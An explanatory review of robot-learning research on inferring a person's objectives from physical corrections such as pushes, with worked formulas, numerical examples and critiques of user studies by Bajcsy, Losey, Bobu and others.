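An instruction in ordinary language can also define what a touch means. *Uni-VLaT* (2026) adds touch to a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a humanoid's movements. In one task, the robot's instruction is to walk forward while it feels pushing on its back and to stop when the contact ends. In another, the instruction is to walk up to a person, hug them gently and let go. The same sensor garment supplies the touch signals for both tasks.

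A physical correction can also be put into words afterwards. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o chooses actions for a KUKA arm that helps a person cook. In the paper's example, GPT-4o chooses to carry a pot to the cutting board, but the person steers the arm towards the stove. The robot detects the departure from its plan, softens its control, and compares the actions available for the objects it knows about, favouring those that best match the direction and speed of the person's movement. Once its confidence recovers, it picks the closest action on its list and adds the correction, in words, to the history that GPT-4o receives before its next choice.

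Zhang, Shao and colleagues call physical corrections "instantaneous, unambiguous, and robust". Their corrections are unambiguous largely because the robot treats each one as a request for an action from a list. The list includes picking things up, placing them, moving and tilting, but not stopping or keeping clear of something. If the person pushed the arm away because it was too close to their face, the robot would still try to match the push to the closest action on the list.

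The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o would repeat a corrected choice when the same situation recurred. It did so in all 20 trials immediately after the correction, in 85% after five or ten further steps, and in 80% after 15. This was a text-only test of the model's memory, so it doesn't show whether the robot had interpreted the push correctly. The cooking demonstration used a real robot arm and virtual objects, and the researchers did not run a user study.

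*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite view, that physical corrections are precise about movement but ambiguous about intent. A driver who steers away from traffic cones may want to avoid the cones, or may only want to change lanes. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model can identify the features they mean, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the distance to a cone. It also suggests how much more or less each feature should matter and gives its confidence. When the words are vague, as in "Stay away!", the system relies more on the physical correction.

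In a simulated task, a robot arm had to carry an object around a block that lay on the shortest route. Moving away from the block also meant moving away from the goal, so a push alone could not show whether the person cared about the block or the goal. The error in the learned preferences was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and words. Using only the language model's suggestion gave an error of 0.043, but the model had also received a description of what the push had changed. Without that description, it did worse.

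Abi Nader and colleagues then tried the system on 12 expert users and 15 non-experts. The experts corrected a Franka arm through a SpaceMouse, a desktop control knob, and the non-experts drove a virtual car with a steering wheel, so neither group pushed a robot by hand. Both groups saw the desired behaviour beforehand, so the researchers could compare it with what the system learned.

With the non-experts, the system learned more accurately from pushes and language together than from either alone. They often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which did not correspond directly to any of the system's features, and the physical correction helped link those phrases to the features. They ranked the combined system first, but did not find it significantly easier to use than correcting the car without speaking.

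Speech was also slow. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark together took roughly three to six seconds, although Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could bring this below a second. The longest touch in TATIC's data lasted less than two seconds, so at the speeds in the study, the person would usually have let go of the arm before the robot had interpreted the remark.

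## How does a robot turn a push into an estimate of what the person wants?

A robot can respond to a downward push by lowering its path only at that point, but a person who wants the mug kept low for the whole trip will soon have to push again. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot use the push to estimate what the person cares about, then finish the task accordingly. Earlier systems learned preferences from corrections but applied them only the next time the robot did the task. Losey and colleagues later gave a fuller account of the method, with simulations and a second user study.

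### A hidden objective

The method represents the person's objective as a set of weights, one for each feature of the task. At any moment, the reward is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ lists the values of the features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ lists their weights, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The product θ · φ is the weighted sum of the features. The term u_h is the torque that the person's push adds at the joints, and λ sets the penalty for pushing.

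The robot can still learn about θ, because people with different objectives push differently. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that pushes which lead to more reward are exponentially more likely:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ e^Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

Here x is the robot's position and velocity, and u_r is its motor torque. Q is the total reward that follows if the person makes a given push now and the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. Each extra unit of Q makes a push about 2.7 times as likely, so the person in the model usually chooses a good push but sometimes a poor one.

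Suppose the person can push the mug down, push it up or leave it alone. If they want it low, these options are worth 2, 0 and 1. If they don't care about its height, either push is wasted effort and worth 0, and leaving it alone is worth 1. Someone who wants the mug low would then push down 67% of the time, and someone who doesn't care would do so 21% of the time. If the robot initially treated the two as equally likely, a downward push should raise its estimate that the person wants the mug low to 76%.

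Treating contact as a disturbance is a special case of the same formula, in which the probability of a push doesn't depend on what the person wants. The two percentages would then be the same, and the robot would learn nothing from the push.

The assumption treats all contact as intentional, so an elbow resting on the robot's arm counts as evidence of what the person wants. It also requires the person to know what they want and to keep wanting it for the whole task. What they want must be a weighted sum of features that the designers have already given the robot.

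Q also assumes that the robot will behave perfectly from the next moment on, so the person in the model pushes as though one push will be enough. A real person who expects the arm to spring back might hold it down for the whole trip, or push it much too far.

### From a force to a path, and from a path to a weight

Calculating all this exactly would take too long. The robot would have to consider every possible set of weights, and everything the person might do next, while the person is already pushing its arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a single best guess at the weights and plan as if that guess were right. As a result, it never moves to find out what the person wants, for example by lowering the mug slightly to see whether they object. They also compare whole paths instead of calculating Q for each push.

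When the person pushes, the robot first reconstructs the path they seem to want, called the intended trajectory:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

The robot's planned path is ξ_r, a series of waypoints. U_h contains the push at the current waypoint and zeros everywhere else, and μ sets how far a given push bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend to the neighbouring waypoints. Without it, only the current waypoint would move, leaving a spike in the path.

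Losey and colleagues use a version of A that ties each waypoint to its neighbours. If a path has five waypoints between its start and goal, and a push moves the middle one down by 15 centimetres, the waypoints on either side of it move down by 10 centimetres and the outer two by 5. The start and goal stay fixed, so, as with the path-bending method of Song and colleagues, the person can't change the destination by pushing.

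Most of the intended trajectory is a guess, because the person's push gives information about only one point on the path and the designers' choice of A determines the rest. Bajcsy and colleagues' original version used a different A, based on acceleration, which turns the same push into a smoother curve.

Next, the robot adds up each feature along both paths and changes the weights by the difference:

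θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Φ is the feature totals, and α is the learning rate. If the intended trajectory has a higher total for a feature than the planned path, the robot increases that feature's weight. It then replans, choosing the path with the highest θ · Φ(ξ), and follows it under impedance control.

The update follows from the exponential assumption after some simplification. The robot looks for the weights that make the push most likely, but it also has a prior belief that the true weights are close to its initial ones, θ₀. It therefore maximises

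θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)], which is the update for a first push. In this derivation α is the variance of the prior belief, so a robot that is confident in its initial weights should use a small α and change them only slightly.

The simplification discards some information. In the exact model, a gentle push suggests that the person cares only a little, because someone who cared a lot would have pushed further. In the simplified version, every downward push is evidence for a higher weight, and only the prior limits how high the estimate goes.

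The robot also repeats the update at every time step, so the weight keeps rising for as long as the person pushes down, and it rises faster if they push harder. It normally stops rising when the arm starts going where the person wants and they let go. Expert dancers used far more force than novices for the same steps, so a robot using this rule would estimate that the experts cared more.

On the other hand, the update needs less than the exponential assumption requires. It uses only the difference between two paths, so the intended trajectory has to be better than the planned one but doesn't have to be the best available. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make this weaker claim their starting point. They point out that a correction may be just an acceptable recovery from what the robot was doing. In their model, the probability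 that a person prefers path a to path b is

P(a preferred to b) = Θ((V_a − V_b)/σ)

where V is a neural network's score for each path, σ is the amount of noise in people's choices, and Θ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a beats b by exactly σ, the person prefers it 84% of the time.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections by 120 people. To infer where a person wanted the arm to go, they calculated how well each possible goal on a grid with one-centimetre spacing explained the correction. Comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced worked particularly well, but the timing of the correction was also informative.

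The way the robot replans connects this method to the experiments on joined partners. After each update, Losey and colleagues have the robot replan from the original start, although replanning only from the arm's current position could save time. A plan that always began at the current position would offer no resistance, so the person could not feel where the robot was heading or whether it needed another push.

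### The mug with one feature

Suppose the robot already takes the length of its path into account, with a fixed weight, and has one other weight to learn, for height. The height feature is 0 if the mug travels at the level of the cabinet top and 1 if it travels at the level of the table, so a lower path scores higher. The weight starts at zero. The robot plans a straight line from the cabinet to the table, which scores 0.3, and the person presses the arm down. The intended trajectory scores 0.5. If α is 1 and the push counts as a single update, then

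θ ← 0 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2

How far the weight lowers the path depends on what the robot gives up by taking a lower one. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the penalty for the extra length is the square of the height score's distance from 0.3. With a weight of 0.2, the planner picks the height score h that maximises 0.2h − (h − 0.3)², which is 0.4, so the mug comes down half as far as the person wanted. If they push again until the intended trajectory scores 0.5, the weight rises to 0.3 and the planned path's score to 0.45. A third such push raises them to 0.35 and 0.475.

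With α at 2, the first push would have been exactly enough. With α at 5, it would have raised the weight to 1 and moved the planned path to 0.8, and the person would have had to push the mug back up. So the number of pushes a person needs reflects the designers' choice of α as much as the strength of the preference.

### Keeping the bend or learning the reason

A simpler robot could adopt the bent path as its new plan without updating its weights. Losey and colleagues simulated both approaches with a person who wanted the robot to carry a cup of coffee around a laptop instead of over it. The robot that updated its weights learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path by itself. The robot that only kept the bends changed its path just near each push, so the simulated person needed more corrections and more effort.

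Learning a weight also affects parts of the task the person hasn't corrected. In another of their examples, a robot has to pass two obstacles. When the person pushes it away from the nearer one, the new plan gives both obstacles more room.

That helps only if the push expressed a general preference. If the person moved the arm aside because it was blocking their view just this once, a robot that keeps the bend makes one unnecessary detour, while a robot that learns a weight changes the rest of the trip. The update can't represent a wish that applies to only one moment. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should carry learned weights over to a new task.

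Losey and colleagues also measured how much the simplifications reduce performance. They used a point robot in a flat world with only two possible objectives, so that a slower method could track the probability of each. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person followed the exponential assumption, normalised regret was 0.62 with the fast update and 0.55 with the slower method. The results were very similar when the simulated person guided the robot back to the path they wanted, so the fast update seems to work about as well when people don't choose pushes in the way the formula describes. However, the slower method didn't probe for information either, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward a robot loses by never testing its guess.

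### Ten people and three tasks

For the first user study, Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 34 from the UC Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-joint Kinova arm carried a cup between a fixed start and goal in about 15 seconds. It made a different mistake in each of three tasks, either tilting the cup, carrying it too high above the table, or carrying it over a laptop. After a practice task, each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used the same impedance control but never updated its weights.

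People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for significantly less time. The cup's path was also closer to the desired one on the feature that needed correcting. Afterwards, participants rated both robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
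| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences were significant but the last two were not, so learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant wrote that the robot seemed to "quickly figure out what I cared about". Another found that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

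Learning from corrections can make a robot's response to a push harder to predict, which is a real weakness. An arm under impedance control always returns to the same path, so people can learn what a push will do. The learning arm replans the whole path, and the person can't see the new weights. If people can't predict what a push will do, they will find it harder to choose a good one, and the exponential assumption depends on their choosing reasonably well. On their second attempt at a task, people did marginally better with impedance control but no better with learning. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

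The statistics for force and time appear to treat the 120 attempts as independent, although only ten people made them, which would overstate how certain the result is. The survey analysis compared the ratings person by person and found large differences. But the "understanding" score included the statement "The robot learned from my corrections", on which a robot that never learns was bound to rate poorly.

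The result is also limited because participants never tried a robot that kept the bent path without learning any weights. The study shows that people prefer a robot that keeps their correction to one that returns to its original path, but the evidence that learning an objective is better than keeping the corrected path comes only from simulation.

### Whose objective was it?

Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objective for participants because they had no way to measure what each person privately wanted. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the robot to follow the desired path with as little contact as possible. The study therefore tests how well people can communicate a given goal by pushing, but not whether a robot can discover a person's own preferences.

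Conveying an assigned goal is easier than conveying a preference of one's own. The participants had just seen the right answer, and it stayed the same throughout. Someone at home may have only a vague idea of how high a mug should travel, and may form a preference while watching the robot. They may also give in because pushing is tiring, as the partners who had practised the diamond path may have done. The robot would then learn the compromise as the preference.

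The experimenters had also told everyone to correct the robot. This removed the problem of accidental contact and meant that nobody put up with a bad path out of politeness or inattention. The study can't show how often people would have intervened without the instruction.

The robot also had an easier job, because it had only one weight to learn in each task and the designers had already picked out the feature whose weight was wrong. In the laptop task, the robot could learn from a push how far to keep the cup from the laptop, but nothing about tilt or height. When a robot has several weights to learn, a single push usually changes several features at once, including some that the person didn't mean to change.

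Later research, including the tests of QuickLAP by Abi Nader and colleagues, has kept the assigned objective. QuickLAP extends the same update by replacing α with a separate value for each feature, and it increases that value for features the person mentions aloud.

To test whether a robot can discover what a person wants, researchers could let people use the arm for a week without telling them what counts as correct. Each person could then choose between the path the robot had learned from them and paths it had learned from other people, without knowing which was which. If people picked their own path no more often than someone else's, the robot would have learned something most people want, such as not carrying mugs too high, but nothing specific to that person.

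### Corrections without an objective

Many recent robots have no explicit objective with weights that a correction could update. Their policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The network learns from human demonstrations, and whatever the demonstrators cared about is spread across its parameters. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use a correction without estimating an objective.

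*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses pushes as training data. DAgger (dataset aggregation) means running a policy, collecting corrections where it fails, and training on them. The person holds a handle on the end of the arm and pushes while the policy keeps running. The arm has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a 15-newton push moves it only 1.5 centimetres, and the person can feel the motion the policy is commanding. A key on the handle records when each correction begins and ends, so the robot doesn't have to work out which contact was deliberate.

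A second, smaller network then learns to add the person's adjustments to the policy's movements. It also predicts how much force objects should exert on the tool when it touches them. With 50 episodes of correction, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% for flipping books upright on a shelf and from 20% to 70% for fitting a belt around two pulleys, in 20 trials of each task. When people took over the arm completely instead of pushing against it, the same kind of network did 45 percentage points worse on the books and 30 points worse on the belt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt change when control passes from the policy to the person.

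Force mattered too. A version of the second network without force succeeded in 70% of trials up to the last stage of the book task, but in only 35% by the end, when the robot has to press the book firmly against the shelf. The task itself required this force, though, and the network didn't use it to estimate how much the person cared about anything.

The second network learns to predict the adjustment a person would make in a situation that looks like the current one. This is imitation, and it is enough for these tasks because everyone agrees on whether a book is standing up. People may disagree, however, about how high to carry a mug. If one person pushes it down and another pushes it up in the same kitchen, a network that predicts a single adjustment will tend towards the average, which neither of them wanted. A robot that represents preferences as weights could keep a separate set for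 each person.

### Steering a policy without retraining it

A push can also redirect a policy immediately, without retraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, tested this in a toy kitchen, where a policy had learned to put a bowl in either the microwave or the sink. When a person moved the arm, that movement replaced the first part of the robot's plan, and the policy continued from wherever the arm ended up. They compared this with letting the person click on an object in the camera image. After a click, the robot used either a basic sampling method or an improved one to generate plans that resembled its training and ended near the chosen point.

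| How the person steered | Robot switched to the intended action | Robot carried out its action successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Clicking, basic method | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Clicking, improved method | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing was the best way to show the robot which action the person wanted, but the robot completed that action less often than with any other method, and slightly less often than with no steering at all. Wang and colleagues explain that the push moves the arm into positions unlike those in the policy's training, and the robot then fails to grasp the bowl. MIT News reported that the framework's success rate was 21 percent higher than without human input, but that gain came from clicking, which raised the figure in the last column from 34% to 55%.

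The robot followed the push literally but treated the click as a hint to reconcile with what it already knew how to do, so the comparison doesn't show that a push carries less information than a click. A robot could in principle treat a push as a hint too. For instance, it could extend the push into an intended trajectory, as Losey and colleagues do, and then look for a workable plan close to that trajectory. Wang and colleagues did not test this and left a user study to future work.

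This kind of steering involves very little inference, because the push selects among actions the robot already knows. The push affects only what the robot does at that moment, unless someone records the correction and trains the robot on it.

Several methods from 2026 try to stop corrections from taking a policy outside what it has learned. *FlowDAgger* (2026) applies to policies that generate movements from random noise. It finds the noise that would have produced a person's correction, then trains a small network to supply suitable noise in future, leaving the original policy unchanged. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns a drawn line, a target point or a rough direction into a draft movement, which the policy then refines. It doesn't use pushes, but drafting and then refining might avoid the failures that Wang and colleagues saw when a push overwrote the plan.

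Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the corrections in *FlowCorrect* "nudges", although the person makes them by moving a virtual-reality controller and never touches the arm. They train a small add-on to the robot's policy to reproduce the corrected movement where the person corrected the robot and leave its behavior unchanged everywhere else. Across four tabletop tasks, including pouring and setting a cup upright, the corrected policy succeeded in 80% of the cases where the policy had previously failed.

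Welte and colleagues want a correction to stay local, because a wider change is more likely to harm than improve a policy that already works elsewhere. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat a correction as evidence of a preference that applies throughout the task, so they want its effect to spread. One could test which of these a robot is doing by pushing its arm around a laptop a few times and then moving the laptop to the other side of the table. A robot that has learned to keep away from laptops should change its route, while one that has only copied the detour may go around the empty space and carry the coffee over the keyboard.

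## Which parts of a correction did the person mean?

A person who presses the mug down may also tilt it without meaning to. The tilt makes no difference if the robot is learning only a weight for height, but if it is also learning a weight for tilt, the basic update treats the tilt as intentional. This is unintended learning, a change in the robot's estimate caused by a part of the push the person did not mean.

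The shape of the arm makes such side effects hard to avoid. Suppose a horizontal arm half a metre long holds the mug, and only the shoulder joint moves. Lowering the mug by 8 centimetres then tilts the arm and the mug by about 9 degrees. A seven-joint arm can lower the mug and keep it level, but only if several joints turn by the right amounts, and a person pressing in one place can't control them all.

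The robot can make the tilt worse when it reconstructs the intended trajectory, because it spreads each push to the neighbouring waypoints. A momentary wobble then tilts a whole stretch of the path.

### Updating one weight at a time

Suppose the tilt feature is 0 when the mug is upright and 1 when it lies on its side, and the robot already has a correct weight of −0.5 for it. The height weight is still zero. The person presses the mug down, and the intended trajectory scores 0.2 higher than the planned path on height and 0.1 higher on tilt. With a learning rate of 1, updating every feature gives

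height: 0 + 0.2 = 0.2

tilt: −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4

The robot now favours a lower path, but it also gives a fifth less weight to keeping the mug upright. The update repeats for as long as the person pushes, and after five steps that weight would be zero.

Losey and colleagues propose updating only the feature that changed most. The height weight then rises to 0.2 and the tilt weight stays at −0.5. The robot chooses which feature to update at each time step, so the person can lower the mug and then level it.

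This rule is a shortcut for a fuller model of which feature the person has in mind:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ e^|J_i · ΔΦ|

Here ΔΦ lists the changes in the features, and J_i is the direction in which they would change if the robot adjusted only weight i and replanned. In this model, a change in one feature can be evidence that the person meant to correct another. If a lower path is also longer, for instance, the extra length is further evidence that the person was asking about height. Calculating J_i takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. Under this assumption, the feature that changed most is always the one the person most probably meant to correct.

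The chosen feature may be only slightly more probable than the others, though. With changes of 0.2 and 0.1, and each J_i given a length of one, the formula gives height a probability of 52% and tilt 48%, but the robot still applies the whole update to height.

The choice also depends on how the designers scale the features. If a tilt score of 1 meant 30 degrees instead of 90, the same tilt would score 0.3. The robot would then change the tilt weight in the wrong direction and learn nothing about height. If the person meant to change both features with one push, the rule would discard one of the changes.

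Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated point robot carrying coffee in a flat world. The simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body as well. They had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person made no mistakes, so updating one weight helped because the robot learned less from accidental pulls, which left the person less to undo.

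### Twelve people and two tasks

For their second user study, Losey and colleagues recruited 12 people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds. The Kinova arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In one task, it carried the cup too high but at the correct angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. Everyone did both tasks with both update rules.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt both wrong |
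|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one weight at a time | Fewer with one weight at a time |
| Final learned tilt | Better with one weight at a time | Better with one weight at a time |
| Final learned height | Worse with one weight at a time | Better with one weight at a time |
| Overall match with the right objective | No significant difference | Better with one weight at a time |

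The result for height was poor even though height was the only thing those participants were trying to correct. This is probably because their pushes sometimes changed the cup's angle more than its height. When that happened, the robot updated only the tilt weight and discarded the intended change in height. Updating every weight would have kept that change, but also the accidental tilt.

Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching task gets more complex, and they expect most real tasks to need several corrections. That is plausible, but the study compared only one wrong feature with two. The rule might not work with ten features, since the chance that some irrelevant feature changes most should grow with the number of features.

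The benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end. People pushed for about as long and as hard with either rule, and the arm's actual path was no closer to the ideal overall. Participants said they had less to undo with the robot that updated one weight at a time, but the experimenters had told them how each robot learned, which may have influenced how they pushed and what they expected.

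### Keeping track of what the robot already knows

An accidental tilt would do less damage if the robot took into account how sure it already was about tilt. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a running estimate with noisy measurements. The filter stores a variance for each weight and replaces the fixed learning rate with a gain. In a simplified case with one weight, where the feature changes by as much as the weight does, the gain is

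gain = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections.

Suppose N is 1, and the robot's estimate of the height weight is uncertain, with a variance of 1, while its estimate of the tilt weight is fairly certain, with a variance of 0.01. The gains are 0.5 for height and about 0.01 for tilt. The push that changed height by 0.2 and tilt by 0.1 now raises the height weight by 0.1 and the tilt weight by only 0.001. Unlike the rule that picks a single feature, the filter can update several weights from one push.

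The drawback is that a confident but wrong robot learns slowly. With a variance of 0.01, it would take about 100 corrections for the new evidence to count as much as the robot's original belief. Losey and O'Malley's full filter reduces this problem by assuming that preferences drift a little between corrections, which keeps the variance from shrinking indefinitely.

A robot that tracks its own uncertainty can also choose situations in which a correction would be informative. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes the arm away from a laptop with a table nearby. The push doesn't show whether the person also wants the robot to avoid the table, so the robot should next start from a position where its path crosses the table. The laptop and table also have to be close enough to the path for a correction to affect them, because no push can show how much the person cares about a laptop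 at the far end of the room.

Once the corrections end, the robot can use its uncertainty to plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate and several alternatives one standard deviation away, and plans for the least favourable. In the example, it would keep away from the table as well as the laptop. That is sensible if crossing the table might be dangerous, but if the person only cared about the laptop, the robot would keep making an unnecessary detour.

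In simulations with 48 possible layouts, the robot learned faster with the filter than with a fixed learning rate. Choosing the layouts helped further, especially when the robot already knew one of the two weights well. The simulated person moved one waypoint at a time towards the ideal path, which violated the filter's assumption about noise. But they never systematically pushed the wrong feature, unlike the simulated person in Losey and colleagues' experiment. Losey and O'Malley did not test the method on real people.

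### Reading several pushes together

People often know they have disturbed something and fix it with their next push. Someone might press the mug down, notice that it has tilted, and twist the gripper until the mug is level. The first push alone suggests that they don't care about tilt, but the two pushes together suggest that they care about both height and tilt.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this problem is unavoidable. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so to redirect the bag they have to squeeze or stretch it a little, then move the other arm to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the next one may learn that the person doesn't mind if the bag is crushed.

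Li and colleagues score a sequence of n pushes under each possible objective θ:

D(θ) = Σ δ^(n−i) R_i(θ) − γ Σ‖u_i‖²

R_i is the reward, under θ, of the path as it stands after push i, and u_i is the push. The factor δ can give earlier paths less weight, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The score D(θ) therefore counts the intermediate paths as well as the last one. The robot compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score achievable under that objective with the same number of pushes. The likelihood of the sequence is approximately e^(D − D*).

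The comparison with the best possible score matters because some objectives are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose the pushes score 7 out of a possible 8 under the objective of moving the bag and preserving its shape, and 9 out of a possible 12 under the objective of only moving the bag. The second score is higher, but someone who didn't care about the bag's shape could have scored much higher by not restoring it. The likelihoods are e⁻¹ and e⁻³, so the pushes are about seven times more likely under the first objective.

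Nine people each gave five sets of corrections to a pair of Franka arms, and the robot had to choose the right objective from three. It was right 82% of the time, or in 37 of 45 sets, when it considered the corrections as a sequence. When it treated them as independent, it was right 31% of the time, about as often as by guessing. It was right 53% of the time when it compared only the final path with the original one.

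Considering the sequence may help less with ordinary corrections. In a browser experiment with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well when there was one simulated robot to correct, and did worse only when there were two. A person correcting one robot arm can often produce a final path that shows everything they want. The method also has to calculate D* in advance for each objective it might consider. This is easy for three objectives, but a robot that learns continuous weights for many features would have to use a sample of the possible objectives.

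### Adding demonstrations and comparisons

Feedback that doesn't require pushing can also show whether the tilt was deliberate. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) let people guide the arm through the whole task, correct part of its movement, or watch different paths and say which they prefer. If a person sees a low path with the mug tilted and an equally low one with it upright, their choice shows what they think about tilt, even if they are clumsy at moving the arm.

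The robot converts all this feedback into comparisons between paths. A neural network gives each path a score R, and the model of a person's choice is

P(a is better than b) = e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b))

If path a scores one point higher than path b, the person prefers path a 73% of the time. Training raises the score of a corrected stretch of path above the scores of the robot's original movement and of slightly altered copies of the correction. Mehta and Losey train three networks to score paths this way, and the robot can ask the person about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree.

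When training compares a correction with altered copies of itself, it favours the version the person produced, even if one of the copies is just as low but less tilted. Accidental tilts that vary from push to push may average out, but the robot would learn a consistent one. Mehta and Losey acknowledge the problem of persistent bias and suggest that asking people to compare paths might reveal it, since a person can judge a path that they couldn't have produced by hand.

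In a simulation of two tasks, six inputs divided equally among demonstrations, corrections and comparisons produced better paths than six inputs of one or two types. In a study with 15 people, each of whom taught one of three tasks, the combined method outperformed all three rival methods at learning to keep away from the person. In the other two tasks (keeping a cup near the table, and scooping and pouring), it outperformed two of the three. The rivals also had six inputs, but two of them rely on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which usually needs far more data. The study shows that the method works with little feedback, but it didn't include a version that used only pushes, so it's unclear how much the comparisons helped real people.

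### When no known feature fits

Misspecification occurs when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt, and the person twists the mug upright. The twist also raises the robot's hand slightly, so the robot learns to carry the mug higher. The person then presses it back down, and the robot learns to carry it lower. When Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried the basic update on a similar case in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the weight on height kept changing and the arm's path wavered.

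The remedies for accidental changes don't solve this. Updating only the most changed feature still updates a known feature, which here is the wrong one. The Kalman filter may even make the robot more confident in its mistake. In the simplified example, one push cuts the variance of the height weight from 1 to 0.5, whatever the person did. The filter measures uncertainty about which weights are right, but it assumes that some set of weights is right.

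More feedback can also make a robot perform worse. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people teaching a robot with DemPref, a method that learns weights for known features from a demonstration and a series of comparisons. DemPref did better than their own method when it had all three relevant features. But when one was missing, its performance got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as information about the two features it had.

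Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate whether any objective it can represent explains what the person did. They add a number β to the exponential model of behaviour:

P(push; θ, β) ∝ e^(β × reward under θ)

When β is 0, the person in the model pushes at random, and when β is large, they nearly always choose the best push. In the earlier example, β was 1, and someone who wanted the mug low pushed it down 67% of the time. That would be 33% if β were 0 and 95% if β were 3. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it. If the best estimate is low for every possible objective, the robot is probably wrong about what the person cares about.

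For whole demonstrations, the robot can check a grid of objectives and values of β. Twelve people guided an arm holding a cup from a cupboard to a table while keeping the cup away from a laptop. Distance from the laptop was one of the robot's three features, and the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When the participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot had low confidence in every objective.

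During a push there isn't time for such a search, so the robot uses a shortcut. It works out how much the push changed the known features, and then finds u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same change. The estimate is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. A push that wasted little effort gets a high β̂, which suggests that the person was trying to change those features. One that wasted a lot gets a low β̂, and the person was probably after something else.

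In a simplified example, a person pushes the robot with 15 newtons of force, and only the downward part of the push affects the mug's height. If the push is 10 degrees from vertical, 14.8 newtons straight down would have lowered the mug just as far, and the squares of the two forces differ by about 7. If the push is 80 degrees from vertical, 2.6 newtons straight down would have been enough, and the squares differ by about 218. The robot's β̂ is therefore 1/32 as large for the nearly sideways push as for the nearly vertical one.

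To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. They could then compare the β̂ of pushes that a known feature explained with the β̂ of pushes that none did. The robot uses these records to estimate w, the probability that its features explain a new push, and changes its weights by

θ ← θ + αw[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

If the height changes by 0.2 and the learning rate is 1, the weight rises by 0.18 when w is 0.9 and by 0.02 when w is 0.1. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β̂ separately for each one. In principle, this also protects known features from accidental changes. A hard downward push is an efficient way to lower the mug but takes more force than tilting it needs, so the robot should learn about height and mostly ignore the tilt.

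### What the robot gains and loses by learning less

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on another 12 people, who corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. In the half of the tasks where the robot had the relevant feature, regret did not differ significantly between estimating β and using a fixed value. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret, its weights changed less, and participants reported less unintended learning.

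They did not rate that robot as significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. This makes sense, because learning less from a twist doesn't teach the robot about tilt. If the person twists the mug upright to stop it spilling, the robot avoids drawing the wrong conclusion about height but still plans to carry the mug at an angle.

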